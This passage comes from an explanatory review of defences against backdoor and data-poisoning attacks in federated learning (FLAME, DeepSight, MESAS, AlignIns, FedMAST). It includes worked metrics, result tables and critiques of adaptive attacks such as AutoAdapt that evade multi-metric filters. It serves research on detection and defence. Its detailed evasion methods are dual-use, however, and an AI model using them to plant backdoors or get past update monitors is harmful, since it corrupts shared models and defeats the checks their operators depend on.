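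DeepSight keeps FLAME's median limit on length but doesn't add noise. Its main innovation is its filter, which estimates how varied each client's training data were. A backdoor is usually a much simpler task than the main one. In word prediction, for instance, an honest client's posts contain many different words, while a client whose data are 50% poisoned does half its training on a handful of words.

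This leaves traces in the output layer, which has one unit for each possible label. Training on a label changes the parameters of its unit most, so the size of the change gives a rough idea of how often the label occurred. For unit $i$, DeepSight adds up the changes in its bias $b_i$ and weights $w_{ih}$ relative to the shared model $G$, then converts the total to a share:

$$E_i = |b_i - b_i^G| + \sum_h |w_{ih} - w_{ih}^G|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

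It then counts the labels whose share is above a certain fraction of the largest share. This fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of labels, whichever is larger. An update is suspicious if its count is at most half the median count.

With four labels, for example, a squared change is counted if it is more than 25% of the largest. An honest client whose changes are 3, 4, 5 and 4 has squares of 9, 16, 25 and 16. All of them are above 6.25, so its count is 4. A poisoned update with changes of 1, 1, 10 and 1 has squares of 1, 1, 100 and 1. Only one is above 25, so its count is 1. If most clients have a count of 4, the boundary is 2 and the poisoned update is suspicious. Multiplying the whole update by ten would not help the attacker, because each square would stay the same share of the largest.

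DeepSight also compares the clients with each other. It feeds 20,000 random inputs to each client's model and to the shared model, and records the ratio between the probabilities the two models give each label. This works without real data because a backdoor tends to make its target label more likely for any input. The server clusters the clients separately by these ratios, by their output-layer shares and by the cosine distances between their output-layer biases, then combines the results into final clusters. It rejects a whole cluster if at least a third of its members are suspicious. Unlike FLAME, it can accept several clusters, so it is more likely to keep an honest group with unusual data.

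### Strong and weak backdoors

Rieger and colleagues tested each half of the defence separately on nine types of smart-home device. They varied how many stages of a Mirai malware attack the backdoor had to hide at once. Hiding more stages makes the poisoned data more varied and the backdoor harder to plant. The table gives backdoor accuracy.

| Stages hidden | No defence (%) | Length limit only (%) | Filter only (%) | Both (%) |
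|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 56.2 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 13.9 | 30.4 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 43.9 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 1.1 |

These results are good evidence for the dilemma. The filter stopped the simple backdoor but hardly affected the most complex one, while the length limit did the reverse. Together they made the attack almost completely ineffective at every level of complexity.

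Changing the share of poisoned data gave a similar result. The filter missed all 25 poisoned updates when the share was 5%, and 6 of them when it was 8% or 10%. Backdoor accuracy was zero in all three cases.

Rieger and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at particular metrics. An attacker who left the output layer unchanged could not train the model to learn the backdoor, even with 90% poisoned data. Another attacker added the label ratios to the anomaly loss, which made those ratios look normal, but the other metrics still exposed the updates. Rieger and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who trained against all the metrics together or one who changed the output layer only a little, either of which would have been a harder test.

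### The price in accuracy

Noise harms the main task as well as the backdoor. In the FLAME paper, a defence using only a length limit and noise reduced main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 78.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. Accuracy fell from 100% to 82.3% on network traffic and from 22.7% to 18.9% on word prediction. The backdoor partly survived on the last two tasks, with an accuracy of about 14%.

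Nguyen and colleagues argue that filtering allows the server to use much less noise, and their results with the full defence support this. But when they combined a simpler clustering method with a fixed length limit and fixed noise, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 60.2% and backdoor accuracy was still 51.9%. The operator would also find it hard to tune the noise on a live system, because they could easily measure the lost accuracy but couldn't tell how much noise was enough without knowing the trigger.

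DeepSight avoids this problem by leaving out the noise, but it also lowers accuracy. Across 24 types of device, main-task accuracy averaged 96.5% with the defence and 97.2% without it. For one brand of light bulb, however, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.7%, so the model would raise a false alarm on about one in six samples of normal traffic.

### After the filter

An attacker who gets past FLAME's filter faces only the length limit and the noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested this case with 200 clients, 80 of them hostile. Each hostile client poisoned a randomly chosen share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that the poisoned updates filled the gap between honest-looking and suspicious ones and the clustering could not separate them.

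The filter increased the attacker's influence. Only a third of the updates it accepted were honest, although 60% of the clients were. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone and zero with all three steps.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that blending in had weakened the updates enough for the noise to average them out. This is only partly convincing, because the updates were strong enough to plant a perfect backdoor until the server limited their length and added noise, and the test doesn't separate the effects of those two steps. The test does show that an attack that passes the filter can still be harmful, and that FLAME can depend entirely on the later steps to stop it.

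DeepSight did better in a similar test. Its filter let through 19 of 80 poisoned updates, but the backdoor still failed. The updates it rejected were mostly those with higher shares of poisoned data. Rieger and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the attacker has to weaken the update to pass the filter, and that the length limit and the honest majority then keep the weakened update from implanting the backdoor. As a further safeguard, the server combines each cluster separately in the last round of training and sends clients only their own cluster's model. If the clustering has separated the attackers from everyone else, only the attackers receive the poisoned model.

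This leaves open whether weak updates could add up over a long attack. Most of the DeepSight tests lasted 10 or 20 rounds. In the longest, the attacker was active for 150 rounds and targeted rare inputs. Backdoor accuracy was 7.1%, below the 11.2% that ordinary mistakes produced without an attack. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of backdoor.

### Independent retests

In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, backdoors and label flipping on MNIST had an average success rate of 22.2% under FLAME and 35.7% under DeepSight, compared with 76.7% under plain averaging. FLAME ranked second among the 17 defences, after FLTrust, but the rates for FLAME and DeepSight were both far above the near-zero figures in their original papers. FLAME did much worse in another retest, with a backdoor accuracy of 79%. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSight's weaker performance to settings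 that do not carry over well between datasets.

The benchmark also tested CRFL, a defence that limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise to them, but has no filter. Average attack success was 76.0%, about the same as with norm bounding or no defence. CRFL and norm bounding used different settings from FLAME, so these results don't directly test FLAME's length limit and noise, but they suggest that an attacker who reliably passed its filter would often succeed. The benchmark used standard attacks, so attacks designed to get past FLAME or DeepSight might do better than these averages.

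Retests can also be wrong. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed* that the code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade several defences, calculated DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly. This made DeepSight much worse at detecting poisoned updates, so 3DFed's results against it are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case in which another team reported that its attack could bypass FLAME, but had implemented only FLAME's clustering and later corrected its paper.

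## Checking several linked metrics at once

DeepSight compared clients on several metrics, but its designers didn't report testing it against an attacker who trained to evade all of them at once. Krauß and Dmitrienko designed a filter called Metric-Cascades (MESAS) to stop such an attacker. It computes six metrics from each client's model, chosen so that correcting one tends to disturb another. An attacker should then face a harder trade-off between damage and stealth than any single metric could impose.

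Different attacks leave different traces, so a filter that checks six metrics will also catch some attacks that a filter with one metric misses. This stops careless attackers, but only a conflict between the metrics would stop an attacker who knows all six and adapts to them.

### The six metrics

For example, a shared model with four parameters might be $G = (1, 2, 2, 4)$ at the start of a round, and one client's model might be $L = (1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 4)$ after training. The client's update is $u = L - G = (0.5, -0.1, 0.2, 0)$, and the metrics are as follows.

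| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $\lVert u \rVert$ | 0.55 |
| Cosine distance | $1 - \dfrac{L \cdot G}{\lVert L \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$ | 0.0053 |
| Count | number of parameters with $u_i > 0$ | 2 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (L_i - \bar{L})^2$ | 0.915 |
| Smallest change | smallest $\lvert u_i \rvert$ that is not zero | 0.1 |
| Largest change | largest $\lvert u_i \rvert$ | 0.5 |

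In the variance formula, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\bar{L}$ is their mean. The server computes every metric for the whole model and for each layer, because a backdoor confined to one layer might barely affect the whole-model values.

Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that each metric detects something another one misses. Two models can have the same cosine distance from the shared model but lie on opposite sides of it, and the count can distinguish them if one client mostly raised its parameters and the other mostly lowered them. A few extreme parameters hardly affect the variance of a large model but do affect the largest change.

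The metrics are also linked. Suppose the attacker in the example halves the update to reduce its Euclidean distance to 0.27. The smallest and largest changes halve too, the variance rises to 1.04 and the cosine distance falls to 0.0014. If honest clients typically had a Euclidean distance of 0.27 and a cosine distance of 0.005, the update would now match them on Euclidean distance but no longer on cosine distance. The count would still be 2, because shrinking an update doesn't change the sign of any entry.

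The count is also difficult for attackers to use as a penalty in training. Training reduces a penalty by using its gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect it. The count jumps when a parameter crosses its old value, but its gradient is zero everywhere else. For example, if the third entry of the update grew from 0.20 to 0.21, the count would stay at 2. Adding the count to the loss therefore provides no information about how to adjust the parameters.

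Minimizing the largest parameter change during training causes a milder problem. The gradient acts only on the parameter that changed most, and once training has reduced that change, another becomes the largest. The attacker can avoid this by capping all the changes after training.

### When two metrics conflict

The earlier example with two parameters shows how two metrics can together create a dilemma that neither creates alone. Honest training there gives $(0, 0)$, and the attack works perfectly whenever $w_1 = 4$. If the server accepts any model within a Euclidean distance of 4 from the honest one, the attacker can send $(4, 0)$, which passes and does full damage. If the server instead requires $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, the attacker can send $(4, -4)$, which also passes and does full damage.

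If the server makes both checks, neither model passes. The point $(4, 0)$ has a sum of 4, while $(4, -4)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.66. To keep the sum at zero, the attacker must set $w_2 = -w_1$, which makes the distance $\sqrt{2}$ times $w_1$. A limit of 4 then allows a $w_1$ of at most 2.83, and the best attack loss is

$$(4 - 2.83)^2 \approx 1.37$$

MESAS relies on this effect, which shrinks as more parameters can share the correction. Suppose the sum covers $w_1$ and 100 other parameters that the attack doesn't need. The attacker can lower each of them by 0.04 instead of lowering one by 4. The distance then rises from 4 to only 4.02, and with both checks in place the best attack loss is about 0.0004. ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of the MESAS experiments, has about eleven million parameters. Most of them affect the main task, so an attacker can't adjust them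 as freely as in this example, but the example shows that a link between two metrics need not hinder an attacker much in a large model.

### How the filter decides

MESAS checks each metric separately for signs that the clients' values come from two different groups, rather than applying a fixed limit. It first takes the median, which should be close to an honest value if most clients are honest. It then measures how far each value is from the median and compares the distances for values above it with the distances for values below it.

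Suppose four honest clients have Euclidean distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three attackers have 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The median is 1.3. The values below it are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 away, while those above it are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 away. Honest values should scatter about equally on both sides, so this difference is suspicious.

MESAS compares the lists using a t-test for different means, Levene's test for different variances, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference in distribution. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both lists came from the same distribution. These tests can miss a single extreme value, so MESAS also flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

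When data are evenly distributed, MESAS acts on p-values below 0.0001. The t-test in the example gives a p-value of about 0.002, so seven clients would be too few to trigger MESAS, but the same gap would be easier to detect among 20 clients. The comparison would also miss poisoned values that lay equally far above and below the median, because the two lists would match.

When a test gives a significant result, a clustering algorithm splits the values into two groups, and MESAS marks the clients in the smaller group as malicious. After checking all the metrics, it removes the marked clients and repeats the process with the rest until no test gives a significant result. Repeating the process helps if several attackers use different methods, because removing one conspicuous group can make another easier to see. With 20 clients, MESAS took about 24 seconds per round, compared with about 0.1 seconds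 for plain averaging.

### An attacker who rescales each penalty

An attacker who simply adds six penalties together will probably match only some of them. Krauß and Dmitrienko give the example of a task loss of 10 and two penalties of 1 and 0.0001. Training will reduce the larger losses and practically ignore the last one, even if the metric behind it is far from normal. Their stronger attacker therefore multiplies each penalty by its own factor:

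$$\text{Loss} = \alpha \, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \cdots)$$

The factors $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ scale every loss up to the level of the largest one. Here they would be 10 and 100,000, so that both penalties start at 10. The attacker calculates the factors once, because recalculating them during training gave worse results. It first trains an honest model on clean data to find out which values are normal. It can also freeze some layers during training, or replace them afterwards with layers from the honest model.

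### The tests on evenly distributed data

Krauß and Dmitrienko trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Each client had 2,560 images, split equally among the classes. After 50 rounds without an attack, 9 of the clients tried to plant a backdoor in a single round. The trigger was a small coloured square in the corner of the image.

They used the same set-up to retest older defences. The table gives backdoor accuracy after the attack. In the second column, the attacker adapted to the Euclidean distance of honest models. In the last column, the attacker replaced the final layer with one from an honestly trained model.

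| Defence | 10% poisoned data (%) | 10%, adapted to distance (%) | 30% poisoned data (%) | 30%, final layer replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.9 | 83.7 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Norm bounding | 42.8 | 83.7 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| Krum | 83.5 | 89.9 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.1 | 85.8 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Median | 44.6 | 74.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| FoolsGold | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 63.5 |
| FLTrust | 23.1 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 45.5 |
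| FLAME | 79.2 | 84.5 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| MESAS | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Adaptation worked most clearly against FoolsGold, which examines only the final layer. When the attacker put an honest layer there and kept the backdoor elsewhere, the result was the same as with no defence. Adapting to distance also defeated FLTrust. Krum and FLAME failed even when the attacker did not adapt, so their results provide little evidence about adaptation. Krum's result also depends partly on chance, since it chooses a single client's model, and Krauß and Dmitrienko accept that chance explains its failure in the first column.

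MESAS kept backdoor accuracy at about 2% throughout. Against the attacker who adapted to distance, the final model was as accurate as one trained only on the honest updates. But this test was not very demanding, because the same attack cut main-task accuracy to 49% with no defence running, and an attacker who does that much damage has probably left traces in several other metrics.

MESAS also did well against other, non-adaptive attacks. Backdoor accuracy stayed below 4% for six kinds of trigger, although two of the backdoors would have stayed below 7% even without a defence. For three untargeted attacks, MESAS classified at least 19 of the 20 clients correctly. It made its worst errors in a test where the attacker put triggers only on images that already had the target label. The backdoor failed, but the reported error rate corresponds to rejecting nine of the eleven honest clients.

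### How much the failed adaptation proves

In the most important test, Krauß and Dmitrienko tried to match all six metrics. With the rescaled loss, they matched the Euclidean and cosine distances and the smallest and largest changes. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, but main-task accuracy fell sharply. They never matched the count. They conclude that the metrics conflict and that MESAS therefore resists strong adaptive attackers.

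This is some evidence for a dilemma, but it is weakened by the fact that the defence's designers also carried out the attacks. They describe the outcome of the attacks that matched four or five metrics but don't report their backdoor accuracy, so it is hard to tell how quickly accuracy fell as the attacks matched more metrics.

Part of the difficulty could come from the loss function, which adds the penalties instead of averaging them. At the $\alpha = 0.3$ that Krauß and Dmitrienko preferred, the task loss starts at 30% of the total when there is one penalty rescaled to match it, but at less than 7% when there are six. Restoring the original balance would take an $\alpha$ of 0.72. This explanation is less likely because they tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and added the metrics one at a time. Still, six competing penalties would be hard to tune even if some update could satisfy them all.

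The failure to match the count is especially weak evidence that the count conflicts with the backdoor. The attacker relied on gradients, and the count has no useful gradient, so the method would have failed either way. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests training against a substitute when a defence's own score has no gradient. The attacker can also edit the update after training. In the example with four parameters, changing the second entry from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the count from 2 to 3 and leaves the Euclidean distance and the smallest and largest changes the same. The cosine distance and variance change only slightly, and would hardly change at all if the entry were tiny. Such edits might not defeat MESAS, which also checks the count in every layer, but Krauß and Dmitrienko don't report trying them.

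The adaptive tests also covered only one round. In a longer experiment of 100 rounds, MESAS kept the backdoor out, but the attackers didn't adapt. As with DeepSight, it remains unclear whether weak updates could add up over many rounds.

Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that a better way to match several metrics might succeed, and suggest that MESAS could then add another, such as the correlation between updates. The explicit limits that Krauß and other colleagues adopted a year later are one such matching method.

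### A retest with random selection

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) retested MESAS in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, while developing a defence of their own. They changed how the server chose clients, but didn't design an attack against MESAS's six metrics. Each round, the server drew 10 clients at random from a pool of 100, of which 45 were hostile. Attackers would therefore outnumber honest clients in about a quarter of rounds and equal them in another quarter.

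On MNIST, three of four backdoors reached 100% accuracy under MESAS. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy ranged from 13% to 93%. Main-task accuracy there fell from 72% without an attack to between 16% and 64%. Ali and colleagues found that MESAS worked well when honest clients always outnumbered attackers, as they had in the original tests.

MESAS can measure the difference between two groups correctly and still remove the wrong one, so this result isn't evidence about whether the metrics conflict. An attacker who outnumbers the honest clients doesn't need to imitate them. The result matters for services that select clients at random, though an attacker share of 45% is far above what seems plausible for a large service.

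### Other defences with several metrics

Adding metrics helps little if they measure much the same thing. Multi-Metrics, another defence from 2023, combines cosine, Euclidean and Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences between parameters) into one score for each client and keeps the 30% of clients that look most normal. Xu, Zhang and Hu tested it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), using evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with 4 of 20 clients hostile. Across six tests with attackers who knew nothing about the defence, backdoor accuracy averaged 61.1%, compared with 61.7% for plain averaging.

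Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker much more information, including every honest update before it sent its own. It needed only one hostile client out of 20 to defeat Krum, but four to defeat Multi-Metrics, where backdoor accuracy reached 99%. The combined score therefore seems to have made the attack harder without preventing it. The attacker also exploited the fact that Multi-Metrics compares clients with each other, which lets attackers make honest clients look worse as well as making themselves look better. MESAS, which Fenaux and colleagues didn't test, compares each client's model with the shared one, so an attacker can't change an honest client's metrics.

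Xu and colleagues' defence, AlignIns, measures the direction of each client's update in two ways. The first metric is the cosine similarity between the update and the shared model. The second is the percentage of the client's largest changes, covering 30% of parameters, that have the same sign as the majority of clients' changes. If there were two such parameters, for instance, and the client increased both while most clients increased one and decreased the other, the result would be 50%. AlignIns rejects any update that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either metric, then limits the length of the remaining updates.

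In the same six tests, AlignIns reduced average backdoor accuracy to 2.2%. The table shows what each part of AlignIns contributed in a separate test on evenly and unevenly distributed data.

| Parts in use | Backdoor accuracy, even data (%) | Backdoor accuracy, uneven data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.9 | 94.1 |
| Cosine similarity only | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Both metrics | 2.0 | 47.0 |
| Both metrics and length limit | 2.4 | 1.7 |

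When the data was evenly distributed, either metric was almost enough by itself, so these results can't show that combining them creates a dilemma. When the data was unevenly distributed, the combination helped considerably, but the backdoor still worked almost half the time until the server also limited the length of updates.

Xu and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about AlignIns. One copied the signs of a randomly chosen honest update, and the other copied the majority's signs. They report that AlignIns resisted both. These attackers adapted mainly to the sign metric, so the tests don't show whether an attacker could satisfy both metrics at once. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack on both metrics but didn't run it. Xu and colleagues' tests do show that an attacker can set signs directly, without a gradient, which is relevant to the count in MESAS.

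In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) later tested AlignIns on moderately uneven data, using an attack that aligns each layer of the poisoned update with honest ones. AlignIns accepted 54% of the poisoned updates and rejected 65% of the honest ones, and backdoor accuracy reached 100%.

Their own defence, FedMAST, applies the idea of linked metrics more explicitly. It computes 22 features of each update and scores some of them in pairs. One pair consists of the update's distance from past updates and the size of its changes in a late part of the network. An attacker might keep the total distance small by concentrating the backdoor in that part, which would then stand out. FedMAST converts each feature to a standardised deviation from the median, $z$, and scores a pair as

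$$\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$$

Two deviations of 2.5 give a combined score of about 3.5, so two moderately unusual features can look more suspicious together than either alone. FedMAST also keeps a history of each client's behaviour, including gradual drifts in the structure of its updates. It normally rejects a client only if at least two of three main scores are too high, but a persistent drift is enough for rejection by itself.

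Subramanian and colleagues designed an attack called CovertLayers to evade FedMAST. It plants the backdoor in the layers most important for making it work, adds noise to the others, and moves the update's direction and length towards those of honest updates. If this weakens the backdoor too much, the attack disguises the update less. Over the last 100 of 200 rounds, backdoor accuracy was 1.0% under FedMAST, 26.2% under FLAME and 98.7% under AlignIns.

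However, the linked pairs don't seem to explain this success. Each of FedMAST's three main scores, including the one that doesn't use pairs, flagged at least 99.5% of the poisoned updates. Because the attacker evaded none of them, the test couldn't show whether evading one score would have made the attack easier to detect with another. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the pair score in a test against constrain-and-scale, the share of poisoned updates that FedMAST caught fell from 99% to 92%, but backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

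The history mattered much more. Against the attack that aligns each layer, the drift score caught 89% of poisoned updates and the other scores caught less than 2%. Without the drift score, backdoor accuracy rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. For another attack, 3DFed, the main scores caught every poisoned update and the drift score caught none. This is good evidence that a defence needs several metrics to cover different attacks, but little evidence about whether one attacker could satisfy them all. Subramanian and colleagues leave attackers who optimise directly against the drift score to future work.

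FedMAST has wide coverage, but it rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates across the six main attacks, and a few clients accounted for many of the errors. It has to recognise the same client from one round to the next, so an attacker who could keep changing identity might avoid being checked against its past updates. In the main experiments, FedMAST also started with a record of 50 rounds known to be free of attacks, which a new service would not have.

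## When an attacker can satisfy the metrics at little cost

An attacker who fails to match several metrics at once may be using a poor search method. The weighted loss makes the search needlessly hard because it keeps pulling each metric towards a target even when the metric already looks normal. Honest clients differ, so the server has to accept a range of values, and an attacker gains nothing by moving closer to the middle of that range. Krauß and colleagues built an attack method, AutoAdapt, on this idea. It defines stealth as a set of limits on the metrics, and a metric within its limits adds nothing to the loss.

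### From a fixed weight to a set of limits

The attacker first trains a few honest models on the clients it controls and computes the defence's metrics for each one. The lowest and highest values of a metric then form its allowed range. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_w A(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_j(w) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

where $A$ is the attack loss and $h_j(w)$ is how far the model $w$ exceeds limit $j$. Each range needs two limits, one for each end.

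Suppose the model has one parameter, the attack loss is $(w-4)^2$, and the server accepts any $w$ up to 2. The best attack that passes is $w = 2$. The penalty method, a standard way to solve such problems, minimises

$$(w-4)^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max(0,\, w-2)^2$$

The second term is zero while $w$ is at most 2 and grows quickly beyond that. The best $w$ is 3 when $\rho = 2$, 2.2 when $\rho = 18$, and 2.02 when $\rho = 198$. The method therefore solves the problem repeatedly, with a larger $\rho$ each time. Krauß and colleagues point out that the weighted loss corresponds to just one of these steps.

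The trouble is that $w$ reaches 2 only if $\rho$ grows without bound. When $\rho$ is very large, a tiny move past the limit changes the loss enormously, which makes training erratic. AutoAdapt therefore uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps $\rho$ moderate and gives each limit a multiplier, $\mu$, that builds up for as long as the model exceeds the limit. With a single limit $h$, the attacker minimises

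$$A(w) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\big(0,\ \mu + \rho\, h(w)\big)^2 - \mu^2\Big)$$

and then replaces $\mu$ with $\max(0,\ \mu + \rho\, h(w))$ before the next step. If $\mu$ starts at zero and $\rho$ stays at 2, the best values of $w$ in the example are 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on towards 2.

Meanwhile, the multiplier rises towards 4. It measures how fast the attack loss would fall, per unit, if the server loosened the limit slightly. If the best attack already lay within the limit, the multiplier would be zero and the attacker would face no trade-off.

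Limits can also lead the attacker to compromises that it would not choose with any fixed weight. In the earlier example with three possible updates, the server accepted metrics up to 7. The middle update had an attack loss of 6 and a metric of 6, but an attacker with a weighted loss never chose it. Under the penalty method with $\rho = 2$, the total loss is 9 for the strong update, 10 for the honest-looking one and 6 for the middle one, so the attacker chooses the middle one.

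The theory guarantees the best possible solution only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not convex. Krauß and colleagues also changed the rule for the multiplier, resetting it to zero as soon as the metric is within the limit, because the two ends of a range would otherwise push the metric in opposite directions. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether AutoAdapt works.

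### How well AutoAdapt worked

The main tests used almost the same set-up as the MESAS tests, again with 9 of 20 clients hostile. The backdoor made the model label green cars as birds, and the share of poisoned data was 10%. The table shows how much training the attackers needed with the limits switched on before their models met those limits.

| Metrics to match | Number of limits | Training needed |
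|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, whole model | 2 | 4–7 batches |
| Cosine distance, each of seven layers | 14 | 1–5 batches |
| Cosine and Euclidean distance, whole model | 4 | 5–15 batches |
| Cosine and Euclidean distance, each layer | 28 | 80–160 batches |

In the hardest case, the models did not fully meet two of the 28 limits, but the remaining penalty was only about 0.00001.

The attack seems to have lost very little. Backdoor accuracy was between 80% and 100% in the attackers' own models and reached 100% in the combined model, while main-task accuracy in the attackers' models was slightly higher than in the previous shared model. However, Krauß and colleagues describe all the tests in the table together, so a reader can't tell whether the models at 80% were the ones with the most limits. In a separate run of 100 passes over the data, a client adapting to both whole-model distances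 soon had nearly the same training loss as one that did not adapt.

The weighted loss could also match both distances for the whole model, once the attackers had tried nine values of $\alpha$. But the smallest and largest parameter changes in its models were abnormal, and MESAS checks both. When the attackers had to match every layer separately, the weighted loss failed on at least one layer, and a defence that examined that layer would have caught them. AutoAdapt succeeded on the same task, which is good evidence that some failures to adapt come from the method. AutoAdapt was also faster, taking 15 to 21 seconds per client compared with 229 seconds to try all nine weights.

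AutoAdapt's metrics tended to end up near the edge of the allowed range. This could mean the backdoor and the metrics conflict, so the attack stops at the limit, as it does at $w = 2$ in the example. But AutoAdapt stops correcting a metric as soon as it is in range, so metrics that started outside it would end up near the edge even if the conflict were slight.

Krauß and colleagues then tested AutoAdapt against actual defences. A simple filter that clustered models by cosine distance had separated the poisoned models from the honest ones when the attackers did not adapt. After adaptation, the filter removed one honest model and none of the poisoned ones, and backdoor accuracy was 100%. AutoAdapt also defeated FoolsGold and Krum, though Krum had failed in the MESAS tests even without adaptation.

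These experiments did not include FLAME, DeepSight, FLTrust or MESAS, so they don't show whether an attacker could satisfy six linked metrics. AutoAdapt needs a loss function for every metric, so the count in MESAS, whose gradient is useless, would still be a problem. The attackers also made up 45% of the clients, so averaging diluted their updates very little. With a smaller share, they might have had to exceed the distance limits to achieve the same backdoor accuracy.

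Other attacks that treat the defence as a set of constraints have had similar success. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports successful targeted attacks on FLAME and two other defences, all of which had withstood an earlier untargeted attack. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies untargeted poisoning in systems where clients add noise to protect their privacy. Its attacks met the constraints of robust averaging rules and still destabilised training or significantly lowered accuracy.

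### Millions of parameters against 28 limits

Geometry helps to explain why so many limits cost the attacker so little. A small change $v$ to the model's parameters changes metric $j$ by about $g_j \cdot v$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of that metric. To leave $k$ metrics unchanged, the attacker needs

$$g_1 \cdot v = 0, \quad g_2 \cdot v = 0, \quad \dots, \quad g_k \cdot v = 0$$

With $d$ parameters, these $k$ equations leave at least $d - k$ independent directions in which the attacker can move. The 28 limits are upper and lower bounds on 14 distances, two in each of seven layers, so they block at most 14 of the roughly eleven million independent directions in ResNet-18.

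Blocking one direction could still hinder the attack if the attacker needed to move in that direction. Suppose the attacker wants to move one unit in a certain direction, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient of the only metric. After removing the part that would change the metric, the attacker can still move $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ units. This is 80% of the original movement if $c$ is 0.6, and 14% even if $c$ is 0.99. If the attack's direction were unrelated to the gradients of the 14 metrics, the attacker would lose on average only 14 parts in eleven million of the movement's squared length.

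A defender therefore needs metrics whose gradients together cover most of the direction the attack requires. This is hard because the defender doesn't know which backdoor the attacker wants to plant.

However, counting directions can exaggerate the attacker's freedom, because the attacker also has to keep the main task working. Every ordinary example that the model must still get right adds a restriction, and there can be tens of thousands of these, far more than there are metrics.

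A limit on Euclidean distance also differs from the equations above because it restricts movement in every direction at once. Spare parameters don't help an attacker whose backdoor requires a long update, as some of those tested by Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. AutoAdapt probably met its distance limits easily because training on data that is 10% poisoned changes a model in roughly the same way as honest training. The dimension argument is therefore stronger against metrics such as cosine distance than against a tight limit on the update's length.

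### Poisoned data that passes five filters

The same problem arises with ordinary training data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker added poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. The defender then removed the 5% of each class that looked most unusual, using one of five filters:

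- distance from the average of the class
- distance from that average along the line that joins the two class averages
- distance from the nearest neighbours
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary

An attacker can easily evade the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned examples close together, so that they all have near neighbours. This weakens Frederickson and colleagues' case for such a filter, because the attacker in their main test had only one poisoned example and so couldn't do this. Filters based on class averages are harder to evade, because poisoned examples that make up 3% of the data barely move an average. Koh and colleagues treated these filters as limits on where the attacker could place examples.

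Koh and colleagues proved that crowding the poison into a few places needn't weaken the attack. If an attacker can produce a certain model with some number of poisoned examples, it can produce the same model with the same number of examples or fewer, placed at only two points, one in each class. The theorem covers two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. It assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class and that the attacker can use fractional copies of an example. Real filters adjust to the poisoned data, so the accepted region moves, and Koh and colleagues argue that it usually moves in the attacker's favour.

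Two of their three attacks start by choosing a bad model for the defender to learn. One of these then looks for examples that would make training stop at that model. Training stops where the gradients of the loss over all the data add up to zero (leaving aside a term that keeps the parameters small). If the clean data have an average gradient $g$ at the bad model, and the poisoned examples amount to 3% of them, the poisoned examples need an average gradient of

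$$-\frac{g}{0.03} \approx -33\,g$$

A filter makes this harder by excluding the extreme examples that have the largest gradients. The attacker responds by choosing a model that makes many mistakes on the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well, so that $g$ is small. The filter therefore creates a trade-off, but how much it protects depends on which bad models the attacker can still produce.

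The table shows the highest test errors that Koh and colleagues achieved with 3% poisoned data. For the emails and film reviews, the figure is the error under whichever filter worked best for the defender.

| Task | Training examples | Features | Clean error (%) | Poisoned error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7 | almost unchanged |
| Telling dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3 | 8 |
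| Spotting spam (Enron emails) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9 | 23.7 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9 | 29.2 |

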